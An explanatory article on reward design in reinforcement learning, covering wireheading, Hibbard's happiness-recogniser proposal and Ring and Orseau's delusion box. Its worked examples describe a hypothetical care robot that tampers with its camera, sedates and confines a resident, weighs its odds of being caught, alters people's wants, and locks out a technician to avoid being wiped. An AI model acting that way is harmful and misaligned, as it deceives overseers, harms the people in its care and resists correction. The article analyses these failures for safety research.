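# Rewarding an AI for what it observes of people, and the goals this produces

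## Reward from what a machine sees, and reward for how things are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical score, called the reward. The system tries actions and comes to favour those that scored well, without being told which action is right. Engineers use the method on robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots.

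When an AI's work concerns people, its designer has to decide what the reward measures. It can measure what the machine's sensors pick up about people, such as a smile on camera, a word of praise or a heart rate. Or the designer can try to tie it to how those people are really faring, which no sensor measures directly. Smiles and welfare mostly go together, so a machine that seeks smiles may have good reason to keep people alive and in good spirits. But it may record more smiles by pestering people, drugging them, or putting a picture of a smiling face in front of its own camera. With either kind of reward, the behaviour that would earn the most can differ from what a machine trained on it ends up pursuing.

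### Agents, policies and values

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, the usual starting point, introduces the vocabulary in its first chapter, *Introduction*, and defines it precisely in its third, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives some information about its surroundings and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new situation. The agent's task is to make the total reward large over the long run. Later rewards often count for somewhat less, in which case the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

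One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its charger. It gets 1 point for each can and loses 3 if its battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, which here might be "search while the battery is high, recharge when it is low". A value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. The trip to the charger earns nothing at the time, but a charged battery leads to cans later, so the trip can have a high value. This is how rewarding an agent for one thing can lead it to work toward something else.

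Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. Sutton and Barto warn designers that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because a program that also earned points for taking pieces might find a way to take pieces and lose the game.

They encourage readers to think of the "state" as whatever information the agent has about its environment. In their example of a bioreactor (a vat of bacteria that makes useful chemicals), the state is mostly a list of sensor readings. This usage is harmless when the readings are good, but with people it blurs the distinction that matters most, so it is better to use two separate terms. The state is how the world is at a given moment, whether or not the agent can sense it, and an observation is what the agent's sensors deliver at that moment.

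### When the agent sees only part of the world

The standard model with both in it is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and two probability rules. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The sensors then deliver an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.) The agent never receives s itself. It has to choose from its record of past observations and actions, which it can compress into a belief state b, a probability for each state the world might be in. After every step it updates that belief:

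b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

In words, it predicts where the world has probably gone and then weights each possibility by how well it fits the new observation.

In a classroom example, a parent has to decide whether to feed a baby. Hunger is the state and crying is the observation, and babies also cry for other reasons. If the parent gets a point for every quiet hour, the reward is observation-based, R(o), because it depends on what the parent hears. If the parent instead gets a point for every hour in which the baby is in fact well fed, the reward is state-based, R(s). On most nights the parent would do the same thing under either reward, but only the observation-based reward gives the parent a reason to wear earplugs, which would block out the crying whether or not the baby had been fed.

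Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish two reward functions. The agent receives the implemented reward, which depends only on the observation o. The intended reward depends on the state s. The agent never sees this reward, which the designer uses as a standard for evaluation. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make much the same distinction between observed and intended reward.

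### Every reward starts from a measurement

A state-based reward is easy to define but hard to implement, because the device or person computing it has only measurements to go on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. The goal is for the office to actually be clean, but the robot sees only part of it, so a designer might reward the robot for seeing no messes. The robot could then get a perfect score by closing its eyes. The paper notes that even the score in a board game has to exist physically, in a sensor or a set of transistors, where an agent with enough reach could interfere with it.

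Having a human do the scoring does not avoid this problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a study of training from human feedback, gives the human judge an observation rule too, which sets the probability of each thing the human might see, given the true state. A doctor's examination and a questionnaire are both measurements, so the designer must choose which measurement to use and how far the agent can influence it. A camera on the robot's head is cheap and runs all day, but the robot can reach it. A doctor who visits unannounced once a month is much harder to influence, but twelve scores a year are very little for a system to learn from.

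Sutton and Barto exclude this difficulty by definition. They draw the agent's boundary around what it can change at will, so they count a robot's sensors and the computation of its reward as part of the environment. Because the reward defines the agent's task, it "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a sensible way to state a learning problem, but for a physical robot it is an assumption, and a robot that can tape over its own sensors can violate it.

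Everitt and colleagues include the weak point in their version of the POMDP, where the observation is O(s; θ) and θ describes the link between the task-relevant features of the world and the input to the reward function. Some variation in θ is harmless, as when a robot turns its head and its view changes. Input tampering begins when the agent moves θ outside the range its designer intended, for instance by putting a picture in front of the camera. Wireheading is the broader term for an agent taking control of its own reward signal by this or any other means. Theorists have studied it closely in idealised agents.

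In principle, a designer can do better with the same sensors. Amodei and colleagues cite a known result that any true objective has an equivalent reward defined over the agent's record of actions and observations. If b(s) is the correct probability of each state given that record, the designer can set the reward to the expected state reward, Σₛ b(s)R(s). When a robot covers its own lens, the record includes that act, so what is on the cover does not raise the correct estimate of how the person in the room is doing. In practice, such a reward often involves complicated dependencies over long stretches of time, which Amodei and colleagues consider prohibitively hard to handle. Someone must also supply R(s) and an accurate model of the sensors.

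Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, separate subjective goals, where the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, from objective goals, where an outside observer such as the designer supplies it. A subjective goal ranks histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, without reference to the environment that produced them. Abel and Ho (2026) write in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that, for an agent that only ever receives observations, wants "must manifest in terms of steering the agent's observable experience". Under a subjective goal, two worlds that give the agent exactly the same history therefore count the same, even if the person in front of the camera is well in one and dying in the other. No clever use of the record removes this limit. An objective goal moves the measurement to the designer, who also has only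 their own experience to judge by.

### A care robot

Here, a goal is protective if it leads the agent to keep people alive, well and free, and intrusive if it leads the agent to follow, confine, manipulate or alter people so that they produce the rewarded observation. The same reward can favour either kind of goal, depending on what else the agent can do. The following example and its numbers are invented.

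A care robot looks after one elderly resident. Over 1,000 minutes, it earns 1 point for each minute its camera shows the resident smiling. Ordinary help with meals and company earns 200 points. Constant hovering, with jokes and prompting, earns 350. The robot could also lock the door and give the resident a sedative that leaves a vague smile, which earns 900, or 0 if someone finds out and stops the robot. Or it could tape a photograph of the smiling resident over the lens, which earns 1,000, or 0 if someone notices.

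If someone stops the confinement with probability q, its expected reward is 900(1 − q), which is more than the 350 from hovering when q is below 1 − 350/900, or about 0.61. If someone notices the photograph with probability p, its expected reward is 1,000(1 − p), which is more than 350 when p is below 0.65. At even odds of discovery, the expected reward is 450 for confinement and 500 for the photograph. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore lock the door rather than hover, even when it is slightly more likely than not to get caught.

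The rule that discovery wipes out the whole score favors the designer. If someone always removed the photograph at minute 500 but the robot kept the points it had collected, it would have 500 points, so even the certainty of discovery would not deter it.

The photograph is clearly input tampering. Hovering and confinement look more like specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way that the rule allows but the designer did not want. In those cases the camera works properly and the resident really is smiling. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, though, the classification depends on which feature of the world matters for the task. The sedative leaves the link to the camera intact if that feature is the smile, but breaks it, as the tape does, if the feature is the resident's contentment.

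Africa and Ting prove a general result about the tape. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that some manipulating action is available in every state and always yields 1, and that every task-focused action yields at most r on average, with r below 1. Then the best policy always manipulates, because manipulating forever earns 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can earn, and each task-focused step yields at least 1 − r less on average than manipulating would.

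With hovering as the best alternative, r is 0.35 and the photograph earns 0.65 more per minute. But Africa and Ting call an action task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing the state, and confinement meets that definition. Including it raises r to 0.9 and shrinks the gap to 0.1. Their lemma separates tampering from all other actions, but it does not distinguish kindness to the resident from cruelty. It also leaves out the chance of discovery, since it assumes that manipulation is always available and always earns the full reward.

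Now add an illness that would end all smiles after minute 400, and a doctor who could cure it in time.

| What the robot does | Points with a doctor | Points without a doctor | Gain from fetching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Hovering | 350 | 140 | 210 |
| Confinement, if nobody stops it | 900 | 360 | 540 |
| Photograph, if nobody notices | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The hovering robot fetches the doctor. Its reward rule contains nothing about health, but health has become an instrumental goal, meaning a means to something else. In Everitt and colleagues' causal test, an event is an instrumental goal if the agent can bring it about and the event raises the agent's observed reward. The robot with the photograph can also help the resident recover, but doing so doesn't raise its observed reward. Calling for help may even lower its reward, because the doctor could notice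 the tape, and each extra percentage point of that risk loses it 10 points. If the covered camera is its only one, the robot can't see that the resident is ill. Being unable to see is a disadvantage when the robot needs its camera to get about, and Everitt and colleagues count this as a partial deterrent to tampering. The deterrent disappears if the reward comes from a separate camera on the wall.

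The confining robot has more to gain from a cure than the hovering one, since it has more smiles to lose. But the doctor may well set the resident free. If the chance of that is q, fetching a doctor increases the robot's reward only when q is below 0.6, the point at which 900(1 − q) equals the 360 it would collect by doing nothing. So the robot may keep the resident alive for as long as it can do so without giving up control.

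This reward protects people only while a healthy person is the best available way to get the observation. A state-based reward of 1 point for each minute the resident is well and free to leave would give nothing for confinement and nothing extra for the photograph. But the designer would need someone the robot could not fool to count those minutes.

### What training leaves behind

That arithmetic shows what would earn the most reward, but a trained robot need not have worked it out. Training acts on behaviour that occurs, so if the robot never got hold of any tape during training, no reward strengthened the habit of taping. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into an agent, and that these patterns need not include any desire for reward. Others expect capable systems to pursue reward for its own sake, and the dispute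 is still open.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why the reward alone does not determine which motivations a system ends up with. Training strengthens whatever patterns inside a system lead to highly rewarded behaviour, and very different motivations can produce such behaviour. A system might pursue the reward itself. It might have some long-term aim of its own and perform well in training because that brings it influence later. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow drives, each useful in some situations, which together earn the maximum reward. Which of these training produces depends on other things, such as which is simplest to represent in the network and what the system had learned before the rewards began.

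The care robot could finish training attached to its points, to the camera's reading, to the smile on the resident's face, or to the resident's welfare. In a training house with a healthy resident and neither tape nor sedatives, the first three would produce the same hovering. The fourth might produce less hovering if the resident finds the robot tiresome, and so earn nearer 200 points than 350. The essay argues that, with flawed rewards in general, the motivation the designer intended is usually not the one that training favours most. It may survive anyway, because training seldom pushes behaviour to the maximum. Outside the training house, the first three motivations would also lead to different behaviour. A robot attached to real smiles would have no reason to use a photograph, though it might still use the sedative. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*,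 stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, and concedes that the model leaves out what a system might conclude by reflecting on its own aims.

Some experimental evidence on how such attachments form comes from a much simpler setting. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in small mazes that the agents saw as images. The agents earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Brown and Young then put each agent into new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it went to. The training reward does not determine which object an agent should choose when the options are, for example, a blue cross and a red ring, but the agents' choices were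 still fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to part of the data, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually affected the choice more than colour did, which is a known bias of image-processing networks.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that fits the reward during training but departs from it in new situations. Brown and Young's mazes contain no people and no sensors to tamper with, so they cannot show whether a robot would learn to pursue the smile or what the camera records. They do show that an agent's goals depend on its training history as well as on the reward. Agents that learned to seek one object and then a second kept some preference for the first. When the two objects shared a shape or a colour, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably, even though the same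 two objects had earned the reward.

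## Hibbard's proposal to reward a machine for the human happiness it recognises

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, who worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a short column, *Super-intelligent Machines*. He expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and far more intelligent ones soon after. He wanted their basic emotion to be "unconditional love for all humans", and proposed to produce it with a reward computed from how people look and sound.

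### Two steps, and what Hibbard hoped for

Hibbard began by objecting to rules such as the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. He thought any such law would be ambiguous, and he worried that a machine would act like a super-intelligent lawyer and look for loopholes. Since intelligence depends on learning, and a learner needs values that define what counts as good or bad, he proposed choosing those values well and letting the machine learn its behaviour.

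In Hibbard's design, engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They then build the trained recogniser into a much more intelligent machine as its source of reward, which is positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. Hibbard called this "hard-wiring". The machine keeps learning about everything else, but its standard of happiness does not change.

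The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and these predictions would count towards its reward. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth. A machine that looked far enough ahead would have a reason to cure diseases.

He did see dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might earn reward by letting unhappy people die, so he warned against reducing its values to a single number. His model was a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He also noticed that love usually includes wanting to be near the loved one, and that a machine with this wish might force itself on people who would rather be alone. He suggested rewarding it when people want its company, so that it would try to be attractive and not try to intrude. (That reward would also favour making people dependent on the machine, which Hibbard did not discuss.)

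The warning about a single number is hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, where the reward is by definition one number and someone has to combine everyone's happiness into it. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard weighted unhappiness more than happiness and weighted the long term heavily. He also suggested continuing to count the dead at the unhappiest possible value, so that killing a miserable person could never raise the score. He later proposed, in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), that the machine value people's long-term life satisfaction. He presented this as a bargain in which any mind that wants much more than human intelligence must value the life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

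### Mannequins and smiley faces

In May 2003 Hibbard posted a draft law based on his design to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. The law, set out in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), would require any learning machine above a certain computing power, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, to start with human happiness as its only value. Experts in human behaviour would train the recogniser.

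Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), objected the same day. He wrote that an imaginary drug, "euphoride", would satisfy this recogniser, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would seem to work until the machine had the power to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex. An intelligent machine would have a model of the world that linked happiness with family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to value much more about her as it learns. Hibbard said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

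The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In it he quoted Hibbard's column and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also used a well-known story about the US Army, which he retells in his essay *Magical Categories* with the warning that it may not be true. In the story, researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It correctly classifies all the photographs they held back, but fails in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the photographs of empty forest on sunny ones.

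Hibbard replied twice. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

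### What the machine knows and what its recogniser rewards

The charge of contradiction confuses the machine's model of the world, which keeps improving in Hibbard's design, with the recogniser, which stopped learning before the machine was switched on. Suppose the recogniser scores a smiling person 0.95 and a plastic figurine 0.99 (both numbers are invented). Even if the machine's model correctly represents the figurine as a centimetre of plastic with no mind, the machine's reward for looking at it is still 0.99. A better model only helps the machine work out which figurines score highest and how to make more of them.

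Yudkowsky (2006) described this as the difference between discriminating and classifying. Any computer can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels. To sort them into smiles and non-smiles, it needs a standard, and the pictures do not contain one. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and the number of ways to sort those forms into two groups is 2 raised to that number. A vast number of these sortings fit any realistic set of training examples. Some of them count figurines as smiles, and extra computing power does not enable the machine to identify the one its trainers had in mind.

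The same disagreement continued in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (April 2012). Hibbard wrote that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, agreed that it could learn them, but said that learning them would give it no motive to act on them. Nate Soares gives a human example of this in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015). People understand that sex evolved for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

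Hibbard's claim that the recogniser would be excellent is a better reply, because it at least addresses the right part of the design. The recogniser may well judge ordinary faces more accurately than people do. But the machine would look for whatever scores highest, including things that nobody had built when training ended. Even if the recogniser errs on only one photograph in a million, the machine can learn to cause that error on purpose. The trainers wouldn't get a chance to correct it in time because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, the machine can't make molecular smiley faces early in its development, so nobody labels one as "not a smile".

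Yudkowsky's argument is also incomplete. He shows that the mistake is possible, but the number of sortings that fit the data doesn't determine how likely a learner is to choose a bad one. Learners have regular biases, as Brown and Young's maze agents did with shape and colour. Trainers could also include dolls, cartoons and photographs among the negative examples. A galaxy of smiley faces is therefore one possible outcome of a flawed recogniser, but Yudkowsky gives no reason to expect that flaw over others.

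Soares argues that the faces would be tiny and numerous because Hibbard's goal contains nothing about the size or moral worth of whatever is smiling, so a machine built to produce as many smiles as possible will make them small and from few resources. Hibbard had not asked for as many as possible, though. In a message of June 2006 he proposed averaging happiness over people, so that the machine would gain nothing simply by increasing their number. This works if the recogniser can identify people correctly, but not if it counts figurines as people. Adding 80 billion figurines that score 1 to eight billion people who average 0.7 would raise the average to 0.97.

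The story about the baby and its mother concerns what training leaves in the machine rather than what would earn the most reward. A machine that grew up among people might become attached to them and never look for easier ways to produce smiles, a possibility that Alex Turner later explored in a thought experiment. Hibbard, however, said that simple values would grow into rich ones in this way in any truly intelligent AI. Durant Schoon (2003), another member of the list, asked why this would happen at all, and why the values would grow in the right direction. Hibbard had an analogy with babies but no mechanism, and babies are born with a great deal of human nature already in place.

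### Letting people correct the recogniser

By 2006 Hibbard had given up the fixed recogniser. In his 2004 design, one set of learning processes keeps relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the machine currently recognises it. Hibbard argued that people agree almost unanimously about what is human, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would not count a smiley face as human.

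Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the old proposal and the new one. He thought that the machine could build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", and that the approval of enough artificial things would outweigh any number of human frowns. He underestimated how much the change helps at the start. If a machine makes its first hundred mannequins in public, people can object, and the recogniser learns from the objection. The weakness is in the phrase "currently recognized set of humans", because once the recogniser counts mannequins that signal agreement as human, their signals affect what it learns next.

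### The error that Hibbard admitted

Others on the list worried about what the machine would do to real people. Schoon imagined an invasion of microscopic "bliss-bots" that adjust people's brain chemistry. In June 2006, Robin Lee Powell said that the machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not call a person in that condition satisfied with life. He said we use those words for people who are active and loved and have meaningful work, and that the machine would apply them the same way. Yudkowsky ends *Magical Categories* with a related objection. Even if the machine classified smiles exactly as Hibbard would, he writes, a powerful enough machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

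Hibbard changed his mind in September 2012. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he wrote that the AI "will maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy. He described this as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already identified. He still maintained that the smiley-face argument was wrong, but said that his admission had made it moot. Soares wrongly cites this note as if Hibbard had conceded that his machine would build smiling animatronic dolls.

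Figurines earn reward because the recogniser misclassifies them, which a better recogniser would not do. Altering people can earn reward even when the recogniser makes no mistakes. Suppose a perfect recogniser measures how satisfied each person is by that person's own standards. An elderly woman wants ten things, including a garden and regular visits from her daughter, and the machine can provide six. Her satisfaction is 0.6. The machine then alters her brain so that she wants only a warm room and a television. Her satisfaction is now 1, and she sincerely says that she is satisfied. The recogniser is right both before and after the operation, so further training has no error to remove.

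| What the machine does | Reward from a perfect recogniser of human smiles | Reward from a perfect recogniser of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Makes tiny smiling figures | No | No |
| Wires people's faces into smiles | Yes | No |
| Alters people so that very little satisfies them | Yes, if they smile | Yes |

A state-based reward for satisfaction would have the same fault, because the woman's satisfaction is part of the state of the world and the machine really has increased it. As with the care robot's sedative, this is specification gaming if the designer asked for exactly what the recogniser measures.

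Hibbard's reply to Powell covers people in a stupor, whom nobody would call satisfied, but not this case. An altered person could still have friends, exercise and a job, and be content with less of everything. Hibbard's 2004 design may make the problem worse, because if people's agreement defines happiness, people the machine has altered will agree that they are happy.

Hibbard's remedy, proposed in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), was to score futures by people's present values. A function u represents a person's values by giving each possible future a score between 0 and 1. If the machine maximises u_later(future), the score comes from the person as she will be, and the machine can raise it by changing her. Hibbard replaced this with u_now(future). The machine builds a model of the person as she is today, lets the model explore a simulation of the future, and uses the score the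 model gives. If a life of television in a warm room would horrify her today, an operation that made her content with it would get a low score. Hibbard also limited the calculation to people alive at the start, so that the machine could not raise its score by creating new people who are easy to please. The scheme relies on his model-based utility functions, which score the machine's model of the world rather than its raw sensations.

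Hibbard did not claim to have solved the problem. The modelled woman looks at the future without living in it. Real people change their minds, so the machine would have to relearn their values from time to time, which Hibbard thought could also be risky. He called the design "intrusive and manipulative" and thought any superhuman AI was likely to be the same. In a 2019 article on Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, he agreed with Russell that nobody should use AI to engineer human preferences, but he was unsure how people today would judge futures in which their own values change. People would welcome some changes, such as losing a craving for cigarettes that they want to be rid of.

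## The delusion box: an ideal agent that can edit its own inputs

Hibbard had argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to mistake a plastic smile for a happy person. One way to examine that reply is to imagine an agent that is as clever as mathematically possible and never makes this mistake. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) modelled such an agent on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of a perfectly rational learner, and worked out what it would do if it could control its own inputs.

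### AIXI

AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings except that some computer program could reproduce them. Each candidate environment is a program q, which takes in the agent's actions and puts out the observations and rewards that would follow. AIXI considers every such program at once. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight and simple worlds count for most. When a program's output differs from what AIXI has actually received, AIXI discards that program. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice of the action aₖ at step k in a single line:

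aₖ = argmax over aₖ Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a given sequence of observations and rewards. The expression in square brackets is the total reward from now until the agent's life ends at step m. The alternating "max" and "Σ" mean that the agent plans to take its best action at each step and averages over the observations and rewards that might follow.

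Suppose only two programs are left, with lengths of 100 and 102 bits. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Waiting would earn 5 points if the shorter program is correct and 0 if the longer one is, while searching would earn 3 and 10. The expected reward is 4 for waiting and 4.4 for searching, so AIXI searches, even though waiting would probably earn more.

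Nobody can run AIXI. A computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but there would be no way to tell when it had settled. Theorists instead use AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score. So if AIXI neglects what its designer wanted, the cause isn't a lack of intelligence.

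### A box between the world and the agent

Ring and Orseau divide the world into two parts. The inner environment contains everything the designer cares about, which for the care robot would be the resident and the house. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and runs whatever program the agent gives it. The inner environment sends out an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

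o = d(oᵉ)

where d is the agent's current program for the box. Each of the agent's actions therefore has two parts, an action in the inner environment and a program for the box. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Later the agent can have it replace the reward, or the entire observation. The box stands for any means of input tampering, and the photograph over the robot's lens is a crude version of it.

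Ring and Orseau put four agents in this world. All four plan as AIXI does, with a prior ρ that gives each candidate world a probability. They differ in how they weight the future and in their utility function u, which scores the history h of actions and observations.

| Agent | Utility | Weight on the future | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward it received, from 0 to 1 | Equal over a fixed number of steps | Yes |
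| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | Halves with each step | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 when it correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | Equal over a fixed number of steps | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as it rules out candidate worlds | All on one distant step | Not consistently |

### When the box becomes worth using

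The reward-seeking agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists, so let P be the probability it gives to that, and let r be the average reward it expects per step without the box. If it tries the box, it can expect at least P × 1, because it gets the full reward if the box is there and can't get less than 0 if it isn't. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. The second term is generous, since it allows the agent a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent is sure to prefer the box once

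P > P × r + 1 − P

which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average of 0.5 will use the box by the time P passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that expects 0.9 will do so by the time P passes 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

The agent switches at these figures at the latest, and may well switch sooner. Suppose it would earn r from ordinary work whether or not there is a box, and nothing from a failed attempt to use one. It then switches as soon as P is above r, so the threshold is 0.5 or 0.9. If a failed attempt loses it no reward, any chance that the box exists is enough to make it switch.

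A designer can delay the switch by increasing the reward for honest work. But the threshold stays below 1 as long as r does, and Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

### A goal that is only a test of observations

An agent given a goal instead of points can still prefer the delusion box. People's goals are usually about the world, but this agent's utility, g(o₁, …, oₜ), is a test of its observations alone. Suppose the designer wants the resident to walk again, and the test is a camera image of the resident crossing the room. Real physiotherapy would produce that image in ten steps, and the box could produce it in three. Each step of delay halves the value, so if the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, the box is worth at least P × 2^(−3) and physiotherapy at most 2^(−10). The agent prefers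 the box once P is above 2^(−7), or 1 in 128, so it will give up on the resident's recovery even when it thinks the box almost certainly doesn't exist.

In general, if using the box takes n steps and honest work takes L, the threshold is 2^(n−L). The argument fails only when the honest route is as short as the faked one, which is rare for tasks worth giving a robot. An agent that uses the box is doing what its goal requires. A goal that concerned the resident would have to refer to the resident's actual state rather than the camera's images, and several researchers have tried to write such goals.

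The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out worlds that held at least half of the agent's remaining probability, so the agent makes roughly −log₂(p) mistakes before it settles on a world with prior probability p. If the real world has a prior of 2^(−1,000), the agent may make about 1,000 mistakes while learning it. The set of all worlds that contain a box is much more probable, perhaps 2^(−20), so about 20 mistakes are enough to convince the agent that it has one. It then programs the box to show only zeros, which it can predict without any further mistakes.

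The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see the house or the resident. The reward-seeking agent only needs to change one number, its reward, so it can still see both and reason about them.

### When someone can alter the agent's code

So far, nothing in the agents' world has been able to harm them. Hutter thought the risk of harm would deter AIXI from hacking its own reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), he wrote that AIXI would probably resist doing so, "just as most humans don't take hard drugs", because it would be unlikely to survive longer that way. In 2012, he still answered "likely no" to whether AIXI would hack its reward, but referred readers to Ring and Orseau.

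The original AIXI can't properly consider its own death. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without imagining that the game could rewrite the player. To address this limitation, Ring and Orseau stored the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast device outside the world runs whatever program it finds there. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

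They then looked at a simple case with only two possible programs: the original reward-seeking agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report zeros. The original program makes the box report a reward of 1 for as long as it is running, and the reward drops to 0 if anything replaces it with the simpleton. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. Since both agents also look equally far ahead, they have the same best policy, and the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves as if its only task were to survive.

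Drugs damage the user's judgement, but the delusion box leaves this agent's judgement intact, so Hutter's comparison between the two fails. The comparison fits the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents better, because they blind themselves. A goal-seeking agent may need information from the real world to stay safe, so it might find a safe place before switching on the box, or it might pursue the real goal after all. A prediction-seeking agent is in a worse position, because anything it learns about a danger is also likely to cause prediction errors.

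An agent's drive to survive depends on expecting more reward from living than from dying, and these models usually count death as zero reward from then on. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which a safe action earns 1 point per step, while a risky one has a 50% chance each time of killing the agent and otherwise earns 2. When step t has a weight of 2^(−t), the safe action is worth 1 in total and the risky one 2/3. The paper also cites work on agents whose rewards are all negative, which can prefer to die. With the delusion box, living is always worth more than dying, because the agent can get the maximum reward at every future step.

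### The people it was meant to watch

Suppose the care robot has such a box and 1,000 minutes left to run. Its score is now the number of minutes its program stays intact, whether or not the resident smiles. A technician is due to visit, and there is a 20% chance that the technician will wipe the program on arrival. If the robot opens the door, it can expect 800 points. If it locks the door, there is a 5% chance that someone breaks in at once and wipes the program, so it can expect 950 points. The robot therefore locks the door.

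The resident's health can still matter to the robot if it affects how long the robot stays switched on. The robot with the photograph gained nothing by fetching a doctor, but if the illness would kill the resident at minute 400 and the family would then cut off the electricity, a cure is worth up to 600 points. If the resident is instead the person most likely to unplug the robot, the robot gains when the resident is too ill to do so. The robot may therefore still protect people as a means to staying switched on, but it would protect those who keep it running, who may not be the people whose smiles it was built to count.

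In one way this robot is less dangerous than the one that locked the resident in. It has no reason to sedate anyone or wire faces into smiles, because the box can give it the same reading without a smiling face. Hutter had also worried that a clever agent would manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward, but an agent with a box doesn't need to. It still has a reason to act against anyone who might switch it off or take the box away.

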